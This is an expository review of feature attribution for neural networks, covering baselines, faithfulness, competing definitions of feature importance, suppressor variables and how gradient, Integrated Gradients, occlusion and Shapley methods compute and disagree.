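# Feature attribution in neural networks: which inputs an output depends on, and what could settle the question

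## The question of which inputs a network's output depends on

Feature attribution is the branch of machine-learning research that studies how much each part of a particular input contributes to a neural network's output. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for working this out. Doctors, banks and scientists want to know what a model's output depends on before they act on it. But the methods often give conflicting results, and nobody has a set of known correct answers to check them against.

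*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. Engineers train a network to find cancer in X-ray images from a general hospital and a specialist cancer centre. Far more of the centre's images show cancer, and the centre prints a small timestamp in the top-left corner of all its images. A network can therefore score well by responding to either the tissue or the timestamp, and its accuracy on images from these two places may be much the same either way. When it labels a new image as cancerous, the doctor would want to know which one it responded to.

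Anyone who suspects that the network relies on the timestamp can run the same image through it with and without the timestamp and compare the outputs. But nobody can list in advance every quirk that a set of images might contain. An attribution method can help find unsuspected ones by shading the image according to importance, so that a bright patch in the corner reveals the network's reliance on the timestamp. This works only if the shading is right, and the right shading depends on the network. A second network trained on the same images might rely on the tissue alone, and then a bright corner would be a mistake.

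### Networks, features and baselines

A trained network is a function, a fixed rule that turns a list of numbers into another number or list. A colour image 224 pixels high and 224 wide reaches the network as 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. The network multiplies these by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple operation to each sum and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same. The last layer produces a score, such as 0.93 for "cancer". Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labels on a set of examples. The weights then stay fixed, and anyone with a copy of the network can inspect every step of the calculation. But the calculation doesn't include a summary of which parts of the image the score mostly depended on, such as one corner, which a doctor would want to know.

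An input feature is one part of what the network receives, such as a pixel, an image patch, a word, or a table column. The investigator chooses how finely to divide the input, and that choice affects the result. Khakzar (2023), in *Rethinking Feature Attribution for Neural Network Explanation*, notes that covering an image pixel by pixel and covering it patch by patch produce significantly different attribution maps.

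*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the most commonly used definition. Let *F* be the network, a function that takes *n* numbers and returns a score between 0 and 1. Let *x* = (*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) be the input and *x*′ a second input called the baseline. An attribution of the prediction at *x*, relative to *x*′, is a list (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) in which *a*ᵢ is the contribution of *x*ᵢ to *F*(*x*). The list is called an attribution map, or saliency map, when it is drawn as a picture with stronger shading for larger numbers. The definition specifies the form of an attribution but not what "contribution" means, and most of the difficulty in the subject comes from deciding that.

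Attribution uses a baseline because blame involves a comparison. A person who blames a crash on ice is comparing it with the same drive on a dry road. Every slot in a network's input must hold some number, so a baseline value has to stand in for an absent feature. Sundararajan and colleagues use an all-black image for object recognition and, for text, a list of zeros that corresponds to no actual word. Removing a feature then means replacing its value with its baseline value and observing the effect on the output.

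Blacking out pixels to test whether the output depends on them can mislead in two ways. If the object in the photograph is black, replacing its pixels with black ones removes nothing. Khakzar suggests that for photographs of birds in flight, the colour of the sky would be a more sensible replacement. A photograph with a blacked-out patch may also be unlike anything in the network's training data, so a drop in the score may be due to the loss of the feature or to the strangeness of the picture.

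By 2022 there were many attribution methods, and *Do Explanations Explain?* (Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues, 2022) points out that methods meant to solve the same problem mark different features of the same image. Choosing the method that marks what a person would mark doesn't solve this, because nothing guarantees that a model uses the features people use. Zhou and colleagues make a similar complaint about SmoothGrad, which was promoted on the grounds that its maps look less noisy than its predecessor's. That may well be true, but nobody had shown that a correct map should look smooth.

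### Claims about the model, and things a person can use

Unlike an attribution, which is a claim about a model, an explanation is something a person can understand and use, so whether it succeeds depends partly on the person. Khakzar makes the observer part of what explanation means and treats attribution as one means of explaining among several. Sarpong and Commey (2026) make a similar distinction in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Attribution divides a single prediction among the features, while explanations can also take the form of similar past cases, rules, or statements of what would have changed the result.

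An attribution can be accurate without being useful to people, or the reverse. A radiologist might learn nothing from a perfectly accurate list of 150,528 numbers. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a hypothetical system that is useful but inaccurate. It answers questions about a text and highlights words in it, choosing random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People would do better at their task with this system because they would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. A study showing that users benefit from an attribution method is therefore weak evidence that its attributions are accurate.

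A claim about the model is also different from a claim about the world, and the worry about the timestamp is about the model. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a simple linear model on survey records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years. They gave it age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. One way of calculating attributions gave body mass index no credit, while another gave it some because it correlates with features the model did receive. Chen and colleagues defend both, for different purposes. Someone refused a loan needs to know what the bank's model responded to, whereas a biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares little about any one model and may prefer to spread credit over every informative feature. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye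 (2026) list several more senses in which a feature can matter.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, two standards that people tend to confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an account of a model's output is to a person. Faithfulness is how accurately the account reflects the process that produced the output. For an attribution, that means how accurately the numbers reflect what the output depends on. The 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still relies on this distinction and still calls validating faithfulness an open problem.

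Guided Backpropagation is one method whose maps look right but are wrong. Given a photograph of a bird, it returns a crisp outline of the bird. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed everything the network had learned. The method still returned the outline, which looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no training. The map therefore can't show what the network learned about birds. Khakzar warns that a map that happens to overlap the lungs will reassure a doctor even when the network is relying on something else.

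The opposite case comes from *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, in which DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt the kind of network that several groups had reported as accurate at detecting the disease in chest X-rays. The negative and positive training images came from different sources, with 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital and 408 positive ones from journal figures and websites. The attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the shoulders and the small markers that show which side of the body is which. Radiologists don't diagnose COVID-19 from these markers, so a reader might well have blamed the attribution method.

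DeGrave and colleagues tested whether the network relied on the markers, as the maps suggested, by swapping markers between positive and negative images. The predicted odds of disease moved with the marker, and by more than when the team swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the image also raised the odds. On images from other hospitals, the network lost half of its predictive performance. The swaps confirmed that the marker affects the output, but they do not show that the map gave it the correct share of the attribution.

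Such shortcuts persist. *RoentMod* describes a tool that edits healthy chest X-rays to add signs of one disease. The edits also raised the probability that existing models assigned to other diseases, which may be a result of shortcuts.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness. They argue that people cannot judge whether an account of a model is faithful, because anyone who understood the model would not need the account. This seems a sound argument against judging maps by eye, but not against involving people at all, since DeGrave and colleagues checked one part of a map by experiment while understanding very little of their network's inner workings.

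### Two ways for ground truth to be missing

Papers on attribution regularly say that there is no ground truth, meaning no independently known correct answer. The phrase covers two different predicaments.

In the first case, we do not know what the network computes. All the weights are available, but nobody can tell from millions of multiplications whether the corner of the image drives the score. If a map highlights the timestamp, the network may rely on the timestamp, or the method may have gone wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues report that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate these two possibilities from each other or from a third, that the test itself had disturbed the image. Better experiments could in principle reduce this ignorance.

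In the second, we know exactly what the function does but still have no unique way to divide the credit between its inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(*x*₁, *x*₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers. If the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1, and we have to decide how much of that increase to attribute to each number.

Integrated Gradients moves both numbers in a straight line from the baseline to the input and credits whichever one is raising the output along the way. On that line *x*₁ is always the smaller, so it gets the whole 1 and *x*₂ gets nothing. The Shapley approach, from game theory, switches the numbers on one at a time and averages the credit over the possible orders. If *x*₁ goes first, the output stays at 0 because *x*₂ is still 0. The output reaches 1 only when *x*₂ is switched on, so *x*₂ gets the credit.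 In the other order *x*₁ gets it, so the average is one half each. Both answers add up to 1 and neither contains an error. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, grant that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective".

Redundant features, which carry the same information, cause the same difficulty in a more familiar setting. Khakzar imagines a network that recognises a Persian cat with full confidence from either the ears or the whiskers. Covering either one alone leaves the score unchanged, so removing one feature at a time suggests that neither matters, although the score obviously depends on them. Giving them equal credit would be reasonable, but someone has to choose that split because nothing in the network determines it.

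Faithfulness is itself loosely defined. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares accepted tests of it. The sufficiency test keeps only the words an explanation picks out and measures how much of the network's score remains. The comprehensiveness test deletes those words and measures how far the score falls. Suppose a film review contains two damning words, and either alone is enough to produce the network's score. An explanation that names only one of them does perfectly on sufficiency and fails comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They take this to mean that "accurately reflects the model's behaviour" is an incomplete specification, which people have to complete according to what the explanation is for.

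Sarpong and Commey call the question of which of two conflicting attributions is correct "usually ill-posed", which leaves room for cases where it has an answer. If the min example had a third input that the function never uses, an attribution that gave it credit would be false as a statement about the function. Zhou and colleagues say much the same of any method that highlights features the model completely ignores. Attributions can therefore be wrong even where no single one is right, and a good deal of useful testing consists of looking for the wrong ones.

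### Whether only the model can settle it

If human judgement cannot settle which inputs an output depends on, evidence from the network itself might. Khakzar and colleagues put this answer in a subtitle, "Model Knows Best". The idea is that labels, annotations and the design of a dataset show only what a network could use. A label records the answer people wanted, a box drawn around a tumour records where a doctor would look, and a carefully built dataset controls which clues are available. To find out which clues a particular network uses, one has to study that network, either through its behaviour on chosen inputs or through its internal workings.

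Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined two image classifiers that both did well on the same public collection of photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in the corner. One classifier, an older design that was not a neural network, relied on the tag. Cutting the tag out lowered its score for "horse", and pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed its answer from "car" to "horse". The other classifier, a neural network, gave nearly the same output when the tag was cut out, and its attribution map highlighted the horse and rider. The comparison is imperfect because the network had first been trained on other images. Still, the tag was equally available to both classifiers, and only experiments on the classifiers themselves could show which one depended on it.

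Attribution maps alone are not enough to establish which inputs a network's output depends on. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found in *Feature salience* that five attribution methods highlight a watermark in a test image whether or not learning the watermark would have helped the network in training.

Building the dataset by hand does not easily solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues revisited an earlier experiment in which the background of each photograph perfectly matched the label, dog or bird, and was treated as the correct attribution. But a network trained on those photographs could reach high accuracy from the background alone, the animal alone, or both. Khakzar raises a finer concern about artificial images in which, for example, a red rectangle determines the label. Even if the rectangle is the only clue, the network might respond to its edges, its whole area or one part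 of it.

Zhou and colleagues also offer the best reason to doubt the strong form of the claim. They assign labels at random and then add a watermark to the images of one class, so that no network can reliably beat chance without using the watermark. High accuracy then proves that the network depends on the watermark, without anyone examining the network's internals. One can reply that accuracy is itself a fact about the model's behaviour, and that it does not show which pixels of the watermark matter. Both replies seem fair, but they also weaken the claim, because a well-designed dataset can provide most of the evidence, with only one measurement taken from the model.

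The claim also doesn't help with the second kind of missing ground truth. Knowing everything about min(*x*₁, *x*₂) did not settle how to divide the credit between its inputs, and knowing everything about a large network would not either. Studying the model can establish the facts about dependence that any division has to respect. The rest is a choice about purposes, and Shanklin and colleagues look for its justification outside the model, for instance in the American rules that require lenders to state their principal reasons for refusing credit.

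The claim would be in doubt if people could reliably tell faithful maps from unfaithful ones by eye, or if knowing the training data were enough to predict what a network relies on. It would be much less useful if careful methods of probing the same model gave incompatible accounts of which inputs the output depends on.

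## What it can mean for a feature to be important

People who agree about everything a network computes can still disagree about whether a feature is important, because they may mean different things by "important". A feature might change the network's output, carry information about the outcome that the network predicts, make the predictions more accurate, or cause the outcome. A feature that is important in one of these senses is usually important in the others, but there can be exceptions even in a network that only subtracts one number from another.

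Raskutti and colleagues separate the meanings of importance by asking when a feature is irrelevant. This is easier than asking how important it is, because it doesn't require dividing credit among the features. They call each definition of irrelevance a "null importance", after the null hypothesis in statistics, which assumes an effect is absent.

### Seven definitions of irrelevance

Let *X*₁, …, *X*ₚ be the features and *Y* the target, meaning the true outcome, such as whether a patient has cancer. The network *f* predicts *Y* from the features. *X*₋ⱼ stands for all the features except *X*ⱼ, and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of".

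| Sense | Feature *j* is irrelevant if | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Global functional | *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*₋ⱼ) for every possible input *x*, for some function *g* | Does the output ever depend on this feature? |
| Local functional | *f*(*z*) = *g*(*z*₋ⱼ) for every *z* close to the input *x* | Does the output depend on this feature anywhere near this input? |
| Pointwise functional | ∂*f*(*x*)/∂*x*ⱼ = 0 | Is the gradient for this feature zero at exactly this input? |
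| Marginal statistical | *Y* ⊥ *X*ⱼ | Does the feature, taken alone, carry information about the target? |
| Conditional statistical | *Y* ⊥ *X*ⱼ given *X*₋ⱼ | Does the feature add information to what the others provide? |
| Predictive risk | *L*₋ⱼ = *L*, the lowest average errors that a chosen kind of model can reach without and with the feature | Would predictions get worse without the feature? |
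| Causal | *P*(*Y* ∣ do(*X*ⱼ = *a*)) = *P*(*Y* ∣ do(*X*ⱼ = *b*)) for all values *a* and *b* | Would changing the feature in the world change the target? |

The functional definitions concern only the network and need no data. Suppose a network computes max(0, *x*₁) + *x*₂. At *x*₁ = −3, small changes to *x*₁ have no effect, so *x*₁ is locally irrelevant there, but it is not globally irrelevant because it affects the output whenever it is positive. If the network computes *x*₁², the gradient is zero at *x*₁ = 0, but any step away from 0 changes the output, so *x*₁ is pointwise irrelevant there without being locally irrelevant. Global irrelevance implies local irrelevance, which implies pointwise irrelevance, but the converses are false.

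Raskutti and colleagues encountered the difference between an output's sensitivity to small changes in a pixel and its dependence on that pixel when they computed gradients for a network that classifies handwritten digits. For images of a zero that the network classified correctly, the gradients were close to zero and the attribution maps were nearly blank. The network assigned the correct digit such a high probability that slightly changing a pixel barely changed the output, even though the output still depended on the pixels.

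The statistical definitions depend only on the features and the target, so they apply even when there is no network. A person's height in inches is marginally relevant to their weight because it gives a good deal of information about it. It becomes conditionally irrelevant once the height in centimetres is known, since it then adds no information.

Predictive risk also depends on the kind of model. Suppose *X*₁ varies between −1 and 1, while *X*₂ and *Y* both equal *X*₁². *X*₂ adds no information, because anyone with *X*₁ can square it. But a linear model can only multiply each feature by a constant and add up the results. It can't square *X*₁, so losing *X*₂ makes its predictions much worse. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for measuring importance, notes that the result also depends on how the analyst removes the feature, such as by shuffling its values or retraining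 the model without it.

In the causal definition, do(*X*ⱼ = *a*) means that someone sets the feature to *a* rather than observing that value. If a drug prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure, it is causally relevant to strokes, even though it adds no information once the doctor has measured blood pressure.

The last four definitions refer to the real outcome *Y*. Replacing *Y* with the network's output turns them into claims about the network's behaviour. Raskutti and colleagues do this for standards of fairness. Demographic parity, for example, requires a characteristic such as sex to be marginally irrelevant to the prediction.

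### Two inputs when either is enough

Logical OR returns 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. For inputs of 0 and 1, it equals min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂). Suppose the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). The output is 1. Removing *x*₁ leaves (0, 1) and removing *x*₂ leaves (1, 0), and in both cases the output is still 1. Removing both reduces the output to 0.

Suppose a function outputs the smaller of 1 and x₁ + x₂. At (1, 1), setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, so removing one feature at a time suggests that neither matters, as it would for a classifier that can recognize a Persian cat from either its ears or its whiskers. Gradients suggest the same, because the sum is close to 2 near (1, 1) and small changes to it leave the output at 1. Both inputs are therefore locally irrelevant at (1, 1), but neither is globally irrelevant, because each affects the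 output when the sum is below 1.

Khakzar and colleagues avoid the mistake by calling a feature null only if adding it never changes the output, whichever other features are present. By that test *x*₁ is not null, because adding it when *x*₂ is absent raises the output from 0 to 1. The test does not determine how much credit *x*₁ should get.

The difficulty is specific to this one input. Suppose the two features are independent fair coin flips and the target is their OR. When *x*₁ = 1, the target is always 1, and when *x*₁ = 0, the target is 1 half the time. A model with both features makes no errors, while the best model without *x*₁ is wrong a quarter of the time, so *x*₁ is relevant in every sense over the whole population.

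### Two inputs that always agree

Suppose instead that *x*₁ and *x*₂ are readings from two thermometers that have agreed in every record. Network A computes *x*₂, and network B computes (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2. Both return the same output on every record, such as 2 on the input (2, 2), so no amount of such data can distinguish them. The made-up input (0, 2) can, because A returns 2 and B returns 1. So *x*₁ is functionally relevant to B but not to A.

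The statistical definitions give the same result for both networks. Each thermometer is informative alone but adds nothing to the other, so either can be dropped without losing predictive power, though dropping both could remove all of it. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) warns that measures of added value can therefore give little or no importance to features that carry a strong shared signal. Such a measure suits someone deciding whether to buy a second thermometer, but it would badly mislead someone who wanted to know whether temperature matters. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) likewise concludes that whether this reduced importance is a distortion depends on what the measure is for.

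Testing on (0, 2) may seem unfair, since the thermometers never disagree. Sarpong and Commey describe a long-running dispute over this. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend setting features independently of one another in almost all cases, because otherwise the attribution confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland, writing about risk management, object that this evaluates the model on inputs that never occur in the data and gives implausibly large attributions to highly correlated features. The answer seems to depend on whether the features could later disagree. If one thermometer breaks and reads 0, A and B will behave differently, and their owner will want to know which one is installed.

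### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues describe the choice as one between being true to the model and being true to the data, and Shapley values can be computed either way. Suppose the thermometers average 0 and now both read 2, and consider network A, which computes *x*₂. Someone who learns only that *x*₁ = 2 can infer that *x*₂ = 2 and so expects an output of 2 instead of 0. An attribution based on this inference is true to the data and gives *x*₁ some credit. An attribution based on changing *x*₁ itself is true to the model and gives *x*₁ no credit, because the output stays the same.

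The version that is true to the data is the one that credited body mass index even though the model never received it. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes a similar case, in which a linear model for a diabetes prediction task ignored seven of its ten variables, yet this version gave all seven non-zero attributions.

Chen and colleagues tried both versions on two tasks. For the first, they trained a model on loan records to predict default, ranked each applicant's features, and replaced up to ten of them with their average values, starting at the top of the ranking. The applicant's predicted odds of default fell much faster when the ranking was true to the model. This result is almost guaranteed, because that ranking starts with the features whose replacement most changes a linear model's output.

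For the second task, they took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Their model tended to use one gene from each correlated group and not the rest. The ranking that was true to the data spread credit over each group and recovered more of the 40 genes. But when they trained another kind of linear model that spreads weight over correlated genes, attributions true to that model also spread the credit. A biologist can therefore get much of the benefit by changing the model without changing the attribution method.

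These are good reasons to want an attribution that is true to the data when the goal is to study drugs or genes. To find out which inputs a network's output depends on, we need an attribution that is true to the model.

### Two inputs that matter only together

Exclusive OR, or XOR, returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ are independent fair coin flips and the target is their XOR. If *x*₁ = 1, the target is 1 only when *x*₂ = 0, which happens half the time. If *x*₁ = 0, the target is 1 only when *x*₂ = 1, which also happens half the time. A model given only one input therefore does no better than guessing, even though the two inputs together determine the target.

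So *x*₁ is marginally irrelevant but conditionally relevant. It is also functionally relevant to any network that computes XOR, since flipping it always flips the output. A researcher who screened features one at a time for an association with the target would discard both inputs.

XOR also shows a problem with the causal definition. The target is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether *x*₁ is set to 0 or to 1, so *x*₁ has no causal relevance by the formula in the table. But in every individual case, changing *x*₁ would have reversed the outcome. Raskutti and colleagues nonetheless list inputs of this kind as causally relevant in their simulations, which seems right but requires a stricter definition that holds the other input fixed.

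### An input that only cancels noise

Let the target *z* and a disturbance *d* each be +1 or −1 with equal chance, independently of each other. The network receives *x*₁ = *z* + *d* and *x*₂ = *d*. The four combinations of *z* and *d* are equally likely.

| *z* | *d* | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₁ − *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

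Suppose a target and a disturbance are independent, and each is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Feature *x*₁ is their sum, and feature *x*₂ is the disturbance. A model that sees only *x*₁ can identify the target when *x*₁ is 2 or −2 but has to guess when it is 0, so it is wrong a quarter of the time. A model that sees only *x*₂ can only guess, because *x*₂ is unrelated to the target. A model needs both features to recover the target every time, which it can do by subtracting *x*₂ from *x*₁. Statisticians call a feature like *x*₂ a suppressor variable.

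*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. A disease is equally common in men and women, but the blood marker for it has a different normal level in each. A model given the patient's sex can subtract the normal level for that sex and diagnose more accurately. A clinician who sees that sex influenced the diagnosis may wrongly conclude that sex is linked to the disease.

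### Should the suppressor count as important?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that an attribution method should mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with the target. They call this condition the statistical association property. In the subtraction example, *x*₁ meets this condition and *x*₂ does not. They present the condition as necessary and not as a full definition of importance.

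Their main argument is that people use attributions to check models, make scientific discoveries and decide what to change in the world, and in each case assume that the highlighted features are related to the target. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example of how this assumption can mislead. A patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes, and the reading is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. Ignoring the noise, a reading of 125 fits both a healthy patient who ate 100 units of carbohydrate and a diabetic patient who ate none. For a given reading, then, a bigger breakfast makes diabetes less likely. Shapley values therefore give carbohydrates a negative relevance, which a careless reader could take to mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

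On the functional view, which underlies gradients and Integrated Gradients, the network depends on *x*₂ and an attribution should show it. If the sensor that supplies *x*₂ fails and always reads 0, the network will output *x*₁ unchanged, which is 0 in half of all cases whatever the target. An attribution that assigned nothing to *x*₂ would be little help to an engineer looking for the cause.

Haufe and colleagues question what "using" a feature means in such a case. If someone edits only *x*₂ in the network's input, the output changes. But if the disturbance changes in the world, *x*₁ and *x*₂ change together and the output stays the same, because the network relies on *x*₂ to cancel the disturbance in *x*₁.

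This matters for fairness if, for example, *x*₂ records the patient's sex. The output *x*₁ − *x*₂ equals *z*, which is independent of sex, so the network satisfies demographic parity. If an auditor sees that sex has a large attribution and orders its removal, the network will have to predict from *x*₁ alone, which is higher on average for one sex, so the removal will create a disparity. Clark and colleagues make a similar point about a network that uses a watermark only to cancel noise, which they say nobody needs to "correct". However, two patients with the same *x*₁ but different sexes get different predictions, which some standards of fairness forbid.

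XOR is a problem for this condition because neither input alone is associated with the target. A method that satisfied the condition would give both inputs zero importance, although together they determine the target. Martin and Haufe accept that looking at features one at a time is not enough when features interact. Their remedy sets the other features to fixed values by intervention. It gives breakfast no importance, but it requires the analyst to know what causes what.

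*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) proposes another remedy. It combines XOR with a suppressor by setting *x*₁ = *s*₁ + *d*, *x*₂ = *s*₂ − *d* and *x*₃ = *d*, with a target that depends on whether *s*₁ and *s*₂ have the same sign. The proposed method, PatternLocal, starts from a linear approximation of the model near one input and adjusts its weights according to how the features vary together in the data. It assigns almost no importance to *x*₃, whereas three standard methods assign it a good deal. But *x*₁ and *x*₂ are also each unassociated with the target on their own, so under a strict reading of the condition they would count as unimportant too.

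The condition would also hide some faults. A badly trained network's output might vary with the scanner's serial number, which has no relation to the disease. A developer would want an attribution to reveal this, but the condition rules out marking the serial number as important.

Haufe and colleagues grant that different people need different information. A developer who wants to discard unused inputs needs to know every feature the model uses, including suppressors. A doctor may want to know whether a highlighted feature has any bearing on the disease. This concession seems to settle most of the dispute. An attribution meant to show what the output depends on should include *x*₂, but nobody should draw conclusions about the disease from it without separately checking how *x*₂ relates to the target. The attribution can't replace that check because, as *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods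 in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) points out, existing methods don't distinguish a suppressor from a confounder, a feature that is associated with the target but only through some outside cause that may be missing in new data.

### When the meanings agree

Raskutti and colleagues prove that some of the definitions coincide under certain conditions. Functional and conditional irrelevance are the same if the target is an exact and fairly smooth function of the features and no feature can be worked out from the others, which is not true of the thermometers. Predictive and conditional irrelevance are the same if the chosen kind of model is flexible enough to represent the true relationship and the measure of error rewards getting all the probabilities right. Marginal and causal irrelevance are the same if someone has assigned the feature's values at random, as in a clinical trial.

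Ordinary data often fail these conditions. Raskutti and colleagues analysed 461 tumour samples of two types, using 300 molecular measurements to predict the type. Half of the measurements had a correlation of at least 0.72 with some other measurement. Integrated Gradients gave high importance to the protein beta-catenin, because the model's predicted probability changed sharply with it. A test for conditional relevance found no sign that beta-catenin added any information about tumour type beyond the other measurements. The same test gave high importance to a small RNA molecule that barely affected the model's predictions.

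Some of this disagreement may be due to estimation error, since 461 samples are few for 300 correlated features. But a biologist who used only Integrated Gradients to find which measurements carry unique information would have followed up the wrong one.

### When something missing drives the output

In all these examples the important features are present in the input. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies networks whose outputs depend on things that are absent. An image classifier may recognise an Irish setter partly by its snout and partly by the absence of another breed's snout. The paper says that a neuron (a unit inside the network) encodes the absence of something if adding that thing to the input lowers the neuron's activation, the number it passes on.

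A small network was trained to separate images that contain a green pixel from images that don't. Its output for "no green pixel" had a positive connection to red and blue and a negative connection to green. For an image without green, Integrated Gradients highlighted the red and blue pixels, which occur in equal numbers in both classes and don't indicate which class an image belongs to. The attribution did not show that the output depended on green.

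Larger networks behave similarly. For each neuron near the end of a standard image classifier, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. Random patches lowered the average activation from 0.18 to 0.16. Patches chosen because they suppressed the neuron lowered the average to 0.03. This is good evidence that particular patterns inhibit particular neurons, but weaker evidence that the classifier relies on the absence of those patterns in ordinary use. Hesse and colleagues support the latter claim with a few suggestive examples, mostly of similar dog breeds.

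Hesse and colleagues trained networks on images of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it and no malignant one did. A common way to discourage a network from relying on the patch is to penalise it during training for any attribution that falls on the patch when it predicts "benign". When the patches were moved to the malignant lesions, a network trained this way identified only 17 per cent of those lesions, apparently because it still treated the lack of a patch as a sign of cancer. Also penalising the patch's negative attribution to "malignant" raised the figure to 43 per cent.

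Whether a feature's absence can count as a "contribution" depends on the baseline. Let *g* be 1 if an image contains a green pixel and 0 if not, and let the score for "no green" be 1 − *g*. An image without green scores 1. A black baseline also scores 1, because it has no green, so there is no difference to attribute. If the baseline contains green, the score rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image, and the whole increase is attributed to *g*.

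The usual definition can handle absences if the analyst picks a baseline that contains the missing thing. This is simple when the input is a table with a column for green. In a photograph, the green pixel could have been anywhere, so there is no particular pixel to credit. The analyst must also have thought of green, out of the countless things absent from the photograph.

Hesse and colleagues avoid part of this problem by changing the image instead of the baseline. To find out what the "no green" output depends on, they compute its attributions for images from the other class, where the green pixel is present and receives a negative attribution. This works with existing methods and requires no guess about what might be missing, as long as the other images include it. But it explains the output for a different image, so a doctor who asks why the network called a particular lesion malignant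 would be shown patches on other people's photographs.

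## How the main methods calculate attributions, and why they disagree

The energy of a moving car is proportional to its mass times the square of its speed. We can write this as *f* = *x*₁ × *x*₂², where *x*₁ is the mass and *x*₂ is the speed, in units that give a particular car a mass, speed and energy of 1. Relative to a baseline of (0, 0), the output has risen from 0 to 1, and the task is to determine how much of that rise is due to the mass and how much to the speed. Five standard methods give four different answers, even though the function is fully known.

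### Five methods on one function

The simplest method is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes very slightly:

*a*ᵢ = ∂*F*(*x*)/∂*x*ᵢ

A computer finds the gradients for all the features together by working backwards through the network from the output. For the car, the gradients are *x*₂² and 2*x*₁*x*₂, so the attribution at (1, 1) is (1, 2). Speed gets twice as much as mass because a 1 per cent increase in speed adds about 2 per cent to the energy, while a 1 per cent increase in mass adds 1 per cent.

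Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the feature's own value:

*a*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ × ∂*F*(*x*)/∂*x*ᵢ

This also gives (1, 2), but only because both inputs equal 1. On the linear function 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ at the input (1, 10), the gradient gives (2, 1) and gradient times input gives (2, 10). The two methods rank the features in opposite orders because the gradient measures the effect of one extra unit, while gradient times input measures the effect of all the units present.

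Both methods use only the slope at the input, so they can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off, as in the nearly blank maps of handwritten digits. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, the function 1 − *e*⁻⁵ˣ rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 0.993 at *x* = 1, but its slope at *x* = 1 is only 0.034.

Removal, which researchers usually call occlusion when they cover patches of an image, scores each feature by how far the output drops without it:

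*a*ᵢ = *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x* with *x*ᵢ replaced by *x*′ᵢ)

A car with no mass or no speed has no energy. Removing either input therefore lowers the energy by 1, so the attribution is (1, 1). These values add up to 2, which is twice the car's energy.

Integrated Gradients collects gradients all the way from the baseline to the input. The user picks evenly spaced points on the straight line between them, computes the gradients at each point, averages them, and multiplies each feature's average by the distance that feature has moved. With infinitely many points this becomes

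*a*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points are enough in practice. For the car, the point a fraction α of the way along the line is (α, α), where the gradients are α² and 2α². Their averages over the line are 1/3 and 2/3. These add up to 1 because adding up the slopes along the line gives the total change in the output.

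Shapley values start from a value function *v*(*S*), which is the output when only the features in the set *S* are present. With a fixed baseline, the absent features take their baseline values. For *n* features, the attribution is

*a*ᵢ = Σ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × [*v*(*S* with *i* added) − *v*(*S*)]

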